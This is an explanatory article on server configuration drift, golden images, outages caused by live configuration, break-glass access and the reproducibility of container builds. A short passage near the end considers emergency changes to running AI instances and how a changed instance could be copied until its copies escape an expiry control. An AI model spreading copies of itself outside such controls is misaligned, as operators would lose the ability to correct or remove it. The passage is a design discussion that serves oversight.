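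### How to measure whether drift has moved

An operator could settle the dispute over drift by making a list like Christensen's list of changed files, but for the storage that survives replacement. Each month, engineers would sort the kept files into the four kinds and count the local settings that nobody had recorded in the recipe or elsewhere. If the count kept rising while the operator replaced the servers every week, drift would have moved into the kept storage.

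Some of those differences would be harmless, so the operator would also need to test their effects. Engineers could start two isolated test servers from one image. They would give the first a copy of everything an old server had kept, and the second only that server's user data and a new identity, then run the same tests on both. Different results would mean something in the old settings, logs or caches was changing the server's behavior. Repeating this with state that was a month, a year and three years old would show whether the problem grew with age.

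The fairest comparison would randomly assign similar servers to be either replaced or corrected in place. Otherwise, a team that replaced its servers might have less drift only because it kept better records.

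## Settings and data that reach servers after startup

A server that inherits nothing from the one it replaced still receives settings and data once it is running. This live configuration comes from outside the image, which raises a second dispute over whether an operator who controls the image also controls how the servers behave. An image passes its tests with the testers' data, but the servers started from it will later receive different data.

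### Why some things stay outside the image

One reason to send settings to running servers is that it is faster than releasing a new image. Stitch Fix needed up to 26 minutes to release an image. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies' sites and filters out attacks, can send a setting to 90% of its servers within seconds, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). Customers use the same system, so a security rule they add takes effect almost immediately.

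Data about attacks changes too quickly to be built into images. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) says that the security company updates its threat data several times a day as it discovers new techniques. Every five minutes, Cloudflare rebuilds a file it uses to detect bots. If it put that file in an image that took 26 minutes to build and deploy, the file would be five versions out of date when it reached the servers.

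Operators also supply passwords and other secrets separately, since a master should not contain them. Servers at different sites often need different values, such as the address of the nearest database. Passing those values at startup lets operators test one image instead of one for each site.

None of these values affects the image's hash. Suppose the shop's forty web servers read the current discount from a shared settings store, and someone types 100% instead of 10%. Within seconds, all forty servers are offering the goods for free, though each still matches the master. Checking an AI instance's weights against a master would likewise miss the instructions, such as system prompts, that operators send after the instance starts.

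### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's customers install its Falcon program on their computers to detect attacks. Part of the program runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company released new versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sent threat data straight to customers' machines, without these stages.

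Version 7.11, released on 28 February 2024, added a way to detect attacks that misuse a Windows channel for passing messages between programs. Each detection rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm while the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests all used a wildcard there, as did the four rules it sent out in March and April.

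At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The program tried to read a value past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that an automatic checker had approved the rule, but the checker was also based on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

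CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected. Macs, Linux machines and any machines that were offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected. Staying a version or two behind protected only customers whose version was older than 7.11.

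Withdrawing the rule did not fix machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) compares the number of Windows machines connected each week. More than 97% of the earlier number were back by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was within the usual weekly variation.

CrowdStrike's build tools now check that the number of fields matches the number of values, and the program checks the length of its list before reading from it. The company tests every new rule, not just the first of each type. It releases rules to a small group of machines first and waits for results before releasing them more widely. Customers can also decide when and where to accept new rules.

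### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on an outage that began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within the customer's usage quota. Separate copies of the program run in each region.

On 29 May, Google began adding a new quota check to Service Control, one region at a time. The faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so nothing failed. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's system copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

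The outage affected more than 70 Google Cloud products and ten office products, including Gmail, according to the status updates collected in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). It did not affect customers' virtual machines that were already running. Google posted its first public notice about an hour late because the system for posting it was also down.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off this check in every region, using a switch they had built for that purpose. According to the status updates, recovery took two hours in most regions and three in us-central1, one of the largest. So many copies of Service Control restarted at once there that they overloaded the database they all read from, and engineers had to slow the restarts.

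Google promised to copy such data to its regions gradually, even when there is a business reason to copy it everywhere at once. It also said it would keep new features off by default, turn them on in stages, and let requests through if a check stops working.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each web request comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a file that lists which features of a request to consider. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes, and in 2025 each new version went to the whole network at once.

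At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare engineers changed who could see certain tables in a database. The query that built the feature file then began returning duplicate entries, which made the file much longer. Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles web requests, had room for only 200 features. The newer of the two proxy versions in use failed when it read the longer file, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

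Cloudflare (2025) gives figures for this file that do not quite agree. It reports that the file normally used about 60 features and doubled in size, which would make only about 120. The list would have had to more than triple to exceed the limit, unless the figure of 60 leaves something out.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. The file was faulty only when the query ran on a part of the database that engineers had already changed. Every five minutes, the network could receive a good file or a bad one, so sites recovered and then failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down by coincidence. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, but the engineers did not focus on restoring an older file until 13:37. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

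Cloudflare did not say how many machines failed. It called the outage its worst since 2019 and the only one since then to stop most of its core traffic. At the time, it released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but did not do the same for configuration.

Cloudflare has since extended the method with a system called Snapstone, which packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them if measurements get worse. The company says that internal changes "in most cases" no longer reach the network instantly (Cloudflare, 2026). A server that receives a feature file it cannot read should now keep using the previous one.

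### Old faults and new data

In all three incidents, the faulty code was already running throughout the fleet before the data that triggered it arrived. Staged release missed the faults because it catches only those that appear during the stages. CrowdStrike's fault had been on customers' machines for twenty weeks, and Google's had been in place for up to two weeks. Waiting longer between stages would not have exposed either fault without the data that triggered it.

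Microsoft had a similar failure on 12 November 2026, but this one was triggered by traffic. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports an executive's account of a bug in an update that Microsoft had begun to release in July. The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then traffic rose while fewer servers were available, and more than 80% of the servers in an important network gateway stopped responding. Microsoft's lab tests had missed the bug because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines.

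Microsoft promised a full report later, so this explanation may change. If it is right, checking configuration files is not enough, because an operator can't inspect customers' traffic before it arrives. Engineers also have to simulate that traffic in tests and leave spare capacity for traffic the tests don't cover.

### Why identical copies fail together

Operators run many servers partly so that some can keep working when others fail. This protection depends on the failures being independent. Suppose each of the shop's forty servers has a 1% chance of failing on any day, independently of the others. At least one will fail on about a third of days, but the chance that all forty fail on the same day is 0.01 to the power of 40, which is effectively zero.

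Suppose instead that all forty servers share one hidden fault, and each day there is a 1% chance that a message triggers it. The average is still 0.4 server failures a day, but the shop now loses every server at once about three or four times a year.

Backup equipment can fail in this way too. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure at a British data center on 20 October 2026. A main controller and a standby were supposed to start the generators if both power lines failed. Engineers had disconnected one line for repairs, but the sensors were on the side of the open switch that still carried voltage. Both controllers used the same sensors and ran the same logic, so when the other line failed, both registered a healthy supply and neither started the generators. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the main disruption lasted just over six hours.

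Golden images make servers more alike, but servers built from different images can also fail together. CrowdStrike's customers ran many kinds of Windows machines, which failed together because they shared one program. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a 2023 outage at the monitoring company Datadog, which it says cost $5 million. Datadog spread its servers across three cloud providers, but the servers all installed an operating-system update during the same period.

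Defenders of identical servers can reply that a shared fault is quicker to diagnose and repair. Google's experience supports them, because its engineers needed only one explanation and one switch to cover all regions. In a fleet that has drifted, each server might need its own investigation. Cloudflare's outage is a weaker example, because its engineers took two hours to focus on the right file. Replacing that file then fixed most of the network.

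This advantage depends on whether the operator can still reach the machines. CrowdStrike corrected its data in 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to recover their computers. Identical servers can also interfere with one another when they all restart together, as Google's overloaded database showed.

Keeping some servers different also limits the damage. Cloudflare happened to be moving customers from an old proxy to a rewritten one. On 18 November, the new proxy returned errors, while the old one kept traffic flowing but gave every request a bot score of zero, so some sites that block bots turned away real visitors. Cloudflare (2025) describes a second outage, on 5 December, in which only the old proxy failed. Because Cloudflare was running both versions, some customers were less badly affected each time.

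That protection was an accidental result of the migration, and maintaining two versions permanently would mean testing and repairing both. It would also bring back some of the differences that golden images are meant to remove. A compromise that takes less work is to keep the software the same on every server but not send new data to all of them at once.

### Treating data like code

The companies' remedies amount to handling live configuration as carefully as a new image. The first step is to check that the data is valid, preferably by running it through the same program that will read it on the servers. CrowdStrike's separate checker failed because it was built on the same false assumption as the rules it was checking. The program on the servers also needs its own checks, in case bad data gets through.

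The program then needs a safe way to handle bad data. Keeping the last good version is often best, but sometimes there isn't one. A bot filter can let all traffic through for an hour with tolerable harm, but a login system that did this would admit anyone. During the November outage, Cloudflare's login service locked users out instead, which was inconvenient but also kept out intruders. Cloudflare now makes this choice separately for each product.

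Releasing data in stages delays its arrival on most machines. Suppose CrowdStrike sent a new rule to 1% of machines, then to 10%, 50% and finally all of them, with half an hour between stages. Half the machines would wait 90 minutes for it, and the average wait would be about 72 minutes. But if the rule crashed machines immediately and engineers stopped the release after the first stage, a fault that could crash 8.5 million machines would crash about 85,000. Ten minutes between stages would cut the average wait to about 24 minutes and should still give engineers time to notice a crash, though not a fault that takes hours to appear.

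Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how fast attackers are moving. Cloudflare calls its speed a feature, but it also concluded that instant release is "rarely necessary" and still allows exceptions. Cloudflare produces a new feature file every five minutes, so a release that takes longer than that will overlap with the next one, and engineers then have to work out which version caused a problem.

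It is hard to say how often these precautions work, because companies publish reports on large outages, but outsiders seldom hear about a bad file that was stopped at the first stage. Cloudflare says its completed changes would have prevented both of its outages, but that is its own judgment. It also reports starting more than 50 releases of one service in a week, without saying how many it reversed. Comparing the failure rates of staged and unstaged changes would require both numbers for each.

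The last precaution is a stop switch, which has to reach servers quickly to be useful. The switch is therefore live configuration that can itself cause an outage, as it did at Cloudflare on 5 December. Engineers urgently needed to enlarge a memory limit to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole, and they released that change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, so they turned it off with a stop switch that took effect everywhere within seconds, although turning it off was not urgent. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had been in the old proxy for years. Sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes.

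## Exceptions: emergency changes, skipped servers and old versions kept on

The third dispute is whether people can follow a rule against changing running servers. Operators who believe in the rule still break it, usually for good reasons, and some exceptions remain long after the reasons for them have gone.

### Why people make exceptions

Outages are the most obvious reason for an emergency change. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* gives the example of an engineer who has to steer traffic away from failing servers sooner than the normal release process allows. The danger, as with Chad Fowler's ageing server, is that nobody undoes or records the change afterward. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who opens a port for remote logins during an incident and forgets to close it.

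Engineers also log in to investigate faults. Google kept remote logins after most of its staff had stopped needing them, partly for debugging and partly because other tools might not work in a disaster. A fault may exist on only one server, and replacing that server destroys the evidence. On the InfoQ panel, Burgess thought that throwing away evidence made systems harder to understand. But Hashimoto expected a replacement from the same image to develop the same fault eventually, which would let engineers reproduce and study it. Chad Fowler conceded that if servers run for less than a day, some faults will almost never appear, and engineers may struggle to explain them when they do.

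A rollout can miss a server because the machine is down or a technician forgets it. If one server in a thousand is unreachable, withholding a security fix from the other 999 would make little sense.

Some customers stay on an old version because their own software depends on how it behaves. Others, like some of CrowdStrike's customers, want somebody else to find the faults first. Burgess also told InfoQ that planes and ships carry computers that are offline much of the time, and that operators can't safely replace the whole disk image on those computers.

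Finally, a team may need a driver or monitoring program that the shared image lacks. Installing it on the team's own servers is quicker than asking the image's maintainers to add it for everyone, and it keeps unwanted software off other teams' servers.

### How exceptions add up

The number of exceptions in place at any time depends on how often people make them and how long each one lasts:

standing number = arrival rate × average lifetime.

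This is Little's law, from queueing theory. It holds once people remove exceptions about as fast as they make them. If the shop's engineers make four exceptions a week and each lasts 26 weeks, there are 4 × 26 = 104 in place. If they still make four a week but each expires after one week, there are 4. Halving the number of new exceptions, with each still lasting 26 weeks, would only bring the total down to 52.

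Exceptions can also affect one another. There are 5,356 possible pairs among 104 exceptions, compared with 6 pairs among 4 exceptions. Most pairs would be harmless, but an engineer trying to explain a fault may not know which ones are.

An average lifetime can hide a few very old exceptions. Suppose engineers grant four exceptions a week, and remove three of them after one week and the fourth after 101 weeks. The average lifetime is 26 weeks and the number open at once levels off at 104, the same as if every exception lasted 26 weeks, but 101 of the 104 are ones that engineers were slow to remove. If they never removed the fourth, the number open would keep rising by 52 a year.

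An expiry date also does little if people renew exceptions without thinking. If the shop's engineers renewed 90% of them at the end of each week, the average lifetime would be ten weeks, and 40 would remain in place.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

One missed server cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million in one morning. Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings.

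According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight used a program called SMARS to fill each customer's order, called a parent order, by sending one or more smaller "child" orders to stock exchanges. An old SMARS feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step earlier in SMARS without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

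In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure at Knight required a check. The flag now started the new feature on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

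The staged release did not reveal the mistake, presumably because the orders that used the flag had not yet arrived. The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded them as complete, but SMARS never received that information.

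Knight's engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly. This made the problem worse, because those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders with the flag now activated it there too.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades of 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of the fault.

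Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). A rival, Getco, helped bail the company out and later merged with it. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation, which had missed a server, could have prevented the whole event. It also blamed Knight for not enforcing limits automatically. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading once the account exceeded it, so the loss kept growing.

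Golden images would have only partly helped Knight. If the engineers had left Power Peg out of the recipe, no new server would have contained it. Comparing image hashes would have exposed the old server at once, but somebody would still have had to compare them. Returning to the previous image would have set Power Peg running on every server, just as removing the new code did, unless Knight first stopped sending orders with the flag.

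Knight had made a similar mistake in October 2011, when it used test data for a weekend disaster recovery rehearsal. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The company corrected that system and added a line to a checklist, but the SEC criticized it for fixing only the exact problem that had occurred.

### Removing exceptions automatically

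The most thorough defence is to destroy any server that someone has touched. Chad Fowler planned to do this with hand-fixed servers, and Slack's Reaper does it after a login. Engineers then have to put any necessary fix into the image before the replacement starts. Fowler still called the method "an ugly optimization" in the InfoQ panel. It would not have caught Knight's eighth server, which was a problem because nobody had touched it. A maximum age for every server deals with that case, as long as the replacements start from the current image.

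Operators can also limit how long access lasts. At Google, engineers who may need control of an important service do not have it permanently. They request it for a limited period, typically less than a day, and a colleague has to approve the request. Any change an engineer makes remains after the access ends, so the change needs its own expiry date.

### Emergency access with a record

"Break-glass" access, named after fire alarms behind a pane of glass, lets operators bypass the normal rules. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes one form that Google uses internally with Borg, the system that runs containers on its machines. Before Borg starts a program, an automatic check normally confirms that a second engineer has reviewed the code and settings and that Google's protected build system produced the program.

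In an emergency, an engineer can skip the check by setting a flag and giving a reason. The system logs the reason with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, another process checks for running programs that break the current rules, including those that got in through the emergency route, and notifies their owners. Google mentions no automatic shutdown, so how long an exception lasts depends on how quickly the owners respond.

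Google sells a similar check to its cloud customers. According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, a customer bypasses it by adding a label to the file that describes what to run. Google Cloud logs every use of the label, even if the image would have passed the check. Afterward, the customer has to delete the running copy and remove the label from the file. If the label stays, every later deployment from that file also skips the check, even after the emergency is over.

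Google Cloud also asks for a written justification in another of its services. Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* shows that the company's security monitoring reports each bypass as a possible attack. AWS's *Implement break-glass procedures* likewise recommends an alarm on every use of emergency access, and a hardware device to prove the user's identity.

The alarms are necessary because an attacker could use the same route. Google's book adds that emergency use has to remain rare, since nobody can pick out an attack from a long list of ordinary bypasses. In *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of the book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues suggest that each team review the past week's emergency uses at its weekly meeting. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice when someone repeatedly opens a system that person doesn't need. The review also shows which everyday tools are missing,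 because a task that often requires emergency access should have a safer, normal method.

A record that an engineer logged in to a server does not show what the engineer did there. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record sessions, and that even a complete transcript can be hard to review. Replacing the server afterward is safer than relying on the log to show that nothing changed, although it cannot undo what the engineer did to other systems.

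### Looking for drift

Nobody logs a forgotten server or a secret edit, so operators also use drift detection, software that compares what is running with what they have declared. Many operators describe their cloud servers, networks and permissions in files for a tool called Terraform, which can list every difference between the files and the running system. A dangerous firewall change can appear in that list beside a harmless change to a name tag, and people who receive too many alerts stop reading them, much as Knight's staff ignored the emails.

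Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents tfdrift, a program that sorts the differences into four levels of severity, using more than 60 rules based on what changed. Changes to access permissions are critical, changes to a server's size are high, and changes to labels are low. Changes that no rule covers are medium.

Bhagvanthakur tested tfdrift in a trial environment of 847 resources on Amazon's cloud and introduced 62 changes. Of these, 8 affected security, 11 affected operations, 9 were changes to labels and descriptions, and 34 came from automatic scaling, in which the cloud adds or removes servers as demand changes. Showing only the top two alert levels cut the alerts from 62 to 17 (73%). Also ignoring a list of expected changes cut them to 12.

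Bhagvanthakur claims that the program kept 94% of the security-relevant changes, but the paper's own count is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. The program missed a change to the software that runs small programs on Amazon's Lambda service because it rated that change as medium. Bhagvanthakur acknowledges that eight changes are too few for a reliable percentage. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

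The 73% reduction depends heavily on the mix of changes. Scaling and label changes made up 43 of the 62, so a fleet with fewer of these harmless changes would get a smaller reduction. More worrying for operators, 80% of the Terraform projects in the trial could not be scanned at first because their settings files were missing. After Bhagvanthakur made the program find these files automatically, it could scan 85%. An exception in the remaining 15% would have produced no alert.

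Detection can also fail when the tool that inspects a server gives a wrong reading. *RIVA* tests a system of two AI agents, which are language-model programs that can run commands and interpret the results. One agent decides what to verify and judges the evidence, while the other devises and runs the checks. They must check an item in two different ways before reaching a conclusion about it, on the theory that two tools are unlikely to fail in the same way.

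Abuzakuk and colleagues compared this system with an ordinary single agent on AIOpsLab, a test environment from Microsoft Research that introduces faults into small cloud services. The agents had to detect a fault, locate it or explain its cause, and they tried each task five times. In some runs, the researchers made one of the tools return a blank result without any error message. The average success rates were:

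| Agents | All tools working | One tool returning blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| RIVA, two checks required | 43.8% | 50.0% |

RIVA did better on both measures, but it still failed at least half the time. It also scored higher with a broken tool than with working ones, which suggests that chance or the particular tasks affected the results. When the researchers required three checks, the success rate fell to zero. AIOpsLab did not offer three ways to check the same thing, so the agents kept trying until they ran out of steps. The researchers call the benchmark too restrictive. They used only one language model, gpt-oss-120b from 2025, and newer models may do better.

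Neither paper follows a real fleet over time. Bhagvanthakur's program had to find changes its own developer chose, and the AIOpsLab faults are more like sudden breakdowns than edits that have gone unnoticed for two years. Terraform also compares the settings of cloud resources, so it would normally miss a file that someone edited inside a server. The studies do not show whether engineers remove the drift after an alert or have fewer outages as a result.

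They also give no dependable figure for how often drift occurs. Bhagvanthakur cites a 2024 report by Firefly, which sells tools for managing cloud infrastructure, for the claim that two-thirds of organizations experience drift every week. Bhagvanthakur does not say whom Firefly asked or how it defined drift, so the figure cannot be used for the arrival rate in the formula.

### A total ban or a short-lived exception

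Chad Fowler argued in the InfoQ panel that, ideally, there should be no exceptions. He thought a mixture of fixed and changeable servers was dangerous because operators might rely on benefits they no longer had. A ban also makes checking easier, because any difference from the image can be treated as a breach, as Traugott and Brown recommended, without finding out whether someone approved it.

The best argument against a total ban is that the normal tools may be broken when engineers need them. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a Friday when a faulty settings change went out worldwide and almost all of the company's public-facing systems began to crash and restart. Many internal tools depended on those systems and became unavailable too. Some engineers thought the office network had failed and went to secure "panic rooms" with backup access to the servers. The check on new programs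 can also fail, which is partly why Google keeps its emergency flag.

Google comes close to a ban for its most important services, where even emergency access requires a second person's approval. It makes one exception, for engineers who would otherwise be locked out of the systems they need to repair. Google stores the keys for this offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session.

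A ban may also lead engineers to hide exceptions. Barrett and colleagues warn that engineers without a good test environment will test on live servers and get around the controls. Engineers who have no approved way to fix an outage might do something similar. A hidden edit is likely to last longer than a logged one because fewer people know it exists.

The harm from a ban on edits depends largely on how fast the normal process is. Suppose all four of the shop's weekly exceptions are edits during outages. If a new image takes 26 minutes, as it could at Stitch Fix, and an edit would take 2, the ban adds 96 minutes of outage a week. If engineers can speed up the release to 5 minutes, the ban adds only 12 minutes, and the case for allowing edits is much weaker.

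An operator of AI copies could let engineers change a running instance in an emergency, with an expiry date, but forbid anyone to copy it. A hand-edited server remains one server, whereas a changed AI instance could be copied, and its copies could be copied too. If the number doubled every week, one changed instance would become 16 after four weeks, and an expiry date on the first would not remove the other 15. Pressure for exceptions may be high in this field. Google already lists the repeated small changes of machine-learning development among the few kinds of work unsuited to human review before deployment, and it uses other controls there.

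An operator choosing between a ban and short-lived exceptions would need to know how each affects outages and hidden changes. Google says that temporary access to its most sensitive roles is "exceedingly rare" but gives no numbers. A fair test would randomly assign similar teams to a total ban or to logged exceptions that expire after a week. After a year, the operator would compare the minutes of outage in each group and check every server's disk against its image to count undeclared changes. The ban would be better if it caused little extra downtime and no more hidden changes than the exceptions did. The operator would also have to compare the ages of the oldest exceptions, because Knight's unused code had been on its servers for nine years and losses like Knight's are too rare to appear reliably in a test of this size.

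## Upkeep: keeping master images rebuildable and up to date

Even if engineers never made an exception, an operator would still have to maintain the master. A stored image doesn't change, but the recipe for building it may stop working, and people keep finding security flaws in the software it contains.

Experts disagree about how much of a problem this is. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) reviewed about 60 publications on Docker, a widely used tool for building and running containers, and found that they disagreed. One psychology paper claimed that packaging software with Docker "guarantees full computational reproducibility", while a guide for data scientists warned that containers from years ago do not necessarily rebuild. Few of the optimistic claims were supported by evidence, so the researchers ran a test.

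### Rebuilding Docker images two years later

A Docker recipe, or Dockerfile, is a short list of steps. A typical one starts from a public base image with Python, installs some packages, and copies in the application.

Malka and colleagues used logs from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and run automatic builds, to find old builds whose exact recipe and settings were known. They excluded builds that relied on passwords or on steps they could not repeat elsewhere, which left 5,298 that had succeeded between July and October 2023. They repeated each one in a fresh virtual machine less than two years after the original, and 3,836 (72%) still built.

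The researchers also compared the new images with the originals. They found the storage locations of 3,620 originals in the logs, but 2,079 of those images were no longer available. They ended up with 1,116 pairs, and the hashes differed in every pair. That was almost inevitable, because no project had used the setting that gives build tools a fixed date. But only four pairs had the same contents in every file, so the dates on the images were not the only difference.

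For 1,096 pairs, the researchers could also list the software packages in each image:

| What matched for every package | Pairs out of 1,096 |
|---|---|
| Exact version | 70 |
| First two parts of the version number | 271 |
| First part of the version number | 406 |
| Package present in both images, in any version | 573 |

The median share of packages that had changed version was 22.6% per pair. Most of these changes were small, and the median falls below 3% if patch updates, such as 3.1.4 to 3.1.5, are excluded. But in 523 pairs, nearly half, at least one package had been added or removed.

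The 72% applies to this set of builds and this length of time. The researchers used their own machines and different versions of Docker, which may have caused some of the failures. Missing base images explained only 43 of the 1,462 failures. Recipes for Docker's official images, which experts maintain, did better, with 106 of 121 (88%) from the same period still building.

The usual advice for making a recipe last is to pin its inputs by naming an exact version of each. Malka and colleagues tested this and other common practices and found only weak effects. Together, the practices accounted for about 5% of the variation in whether an image still built and 12% of the variation in how many packages kept their exact versions. The researchers suspect that other changes, such as updates to the base image, hide some of the benefit.

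Some of the differences have nothing to do with age. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 GitHub projects and built each one's image twice in a row on the same system. Of the 1,123 projects that built, only 30 produced identical images. Fixing the dates made another 209 identical. The remaining 884 differed, often because the build had left logs or temporary files in the image. Since two builds in a row rarely match, the lack of matching hashes after two years is weak evidence of ageing, and the changes in package versions are better evidence.

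Solarin's 877 failed projects are not evidence of ageing either. Some may never have built without special settings, and the count includes download errors and builds that timed out.

### Why Nix packages did better

The same three researchers had earlier got much better results with Nix, a package manager that names each package by a hash of its inputs. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025), they took 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection from 2017 to 2023 and ran 709,816 builds. More than 99% of the packages in every snapshot still built. In all but one snapshot, between 69% and 91% of the packages were bit-for-bit identical to the originals.

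The exception was the June 2020 snapshot, in which only 6% of Python packages were identical, a drop of almost 90 percentage points. An update to pip, the program that installs Python packages, caused the drop by changing how pip compiled files. The fault in this shared tool affected thousands of packages whose own recipes were fine. By April 2023, the figure for Python was 98%.

Nix does better partly because its recipes specify every input exactly. If a Dockerfile says to install the package "flask" without a version number, Docker installs whichever version is current on the day of the build. A Nix recipe still specifies the same inputs two years later, and the build can't access anything else.

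Those inputs also have to exist. Malka and colleagues took them from Nix's public cache, which had a policy of never deleting anything, and did not test whether the original download sites still worked. The Nix community was discussing whether to prune the cache at the time, and the NixOS Foundation had to promise to keep the snapshots that the study needed. The 99% rate therefore applies to good recipes with a complete archive, and could be lower without the archive.

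The researchers do not claim to know exactly why Nix packages are so often identical when rebuilt, but they mention Nix's design and the Reproducible Builds project's decade of work on common build tools. Much of the improvement was unintentional. Of 100 repairs they examined, 76 were routine package updates, and in 93 the developers never mentioned reproducibility.

The three experiments measured different things:

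| Study | What was built | Time between builds | Still built | Bit-identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malka and colleagues, Docker | Whole images | Under 2 years | 72% | None |
| Solarin, Docker | Whole images | Two builds in a row | 56% built at all | 2.7% of those that built |
| Malka and colleagues, Nix | Single packages | About 1 to 7 years | Over 99% | 69% to 91%, except in 2020 |

Nix's 99% and Docker's 72% are not directly comparable, because each Nix build made one package, using finished copies of everything it depended on, while each Docker build made a whole image. If an image needs 205 packages, and each independently has a 99.8% chance of building, the chance that all of them build is 0.998 to the power of 205, or about 66%, which is lower than Docker's 72%. This does not mean that Nix is worse, because real failures are not independent and most Docker builds download finished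 packages rather than compiling them. The Nix packages also came from one curated collection, while the Docker images came from thousands of separate projects.

### Rebuilding often or rarely

A recipe that always gives the same image also reproduces its security flaws. Operators who pin every version have to update the pins themselves, but without pins they get new versions whether or not they are ready for them. This is why Malka and colleagues found opposite advice about the same line of a Dockerfile. One compromise is to pin everything and use a tool that regularly proposes newer versions for engineers to test.

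Frequent rebuilds also make it easier to find out why a recipe broke. Suppose a company has 50 masters, and their recipes break at a steady rate of about 1.36% a month, which would leave 28% broken after two years. If the company rebuilds every master monthly and repairs what has broken, it will make about 16 repairs in two years, or one every six weeks. If it waits two years, it will find 14 broken recipes at once. The number of repairs is similar, but with monthly rebuilds engineers have only a month of outside changes to search for the cause.

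Waiting to rebuild causes the most trouble when an urgent security fix is needed. The engineers may first have to repair the recipe. If the build then succeeds, it may change a fifth of the packages, and they have to test all of those changes to release one fix. They could instead start a server from the old image, install the fix by hand and save the result as the new master. That is faster, but the recipe no longer matches the master, and after a few such fixes the master has the drift that golden images were meant to prevent.

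### Known flaws in images that haven't changed

An image can pass every security test when an operator releases it and fail the same tests a year later. For example, a flaw in zlib, a common compression library, received its number in the public catalogue of flaws in 2026. Older images with an affected version of zlib already had the flaw, but before then a scanner could not have reported it by that number.

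Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, measured how common such flaws are on Docker Hub, the main public registry for container images. They ranked images by how often people downloaded them or other images built on them, then scanned the current version of each of the top 52,895, which accounted for 84.7% of all recorded downloads. They found at least one known flaw in 96.3% of the images and a critical one in 93.4%.

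Images updated within the past year had a median of 414 reported flaws, compared with 1,085 for older ones. Some of that gap may exist because neglected projects differ in other ways, such as containing more software. Popularity made almost no difference, so heavy use alone does not make a base image a safer choice.

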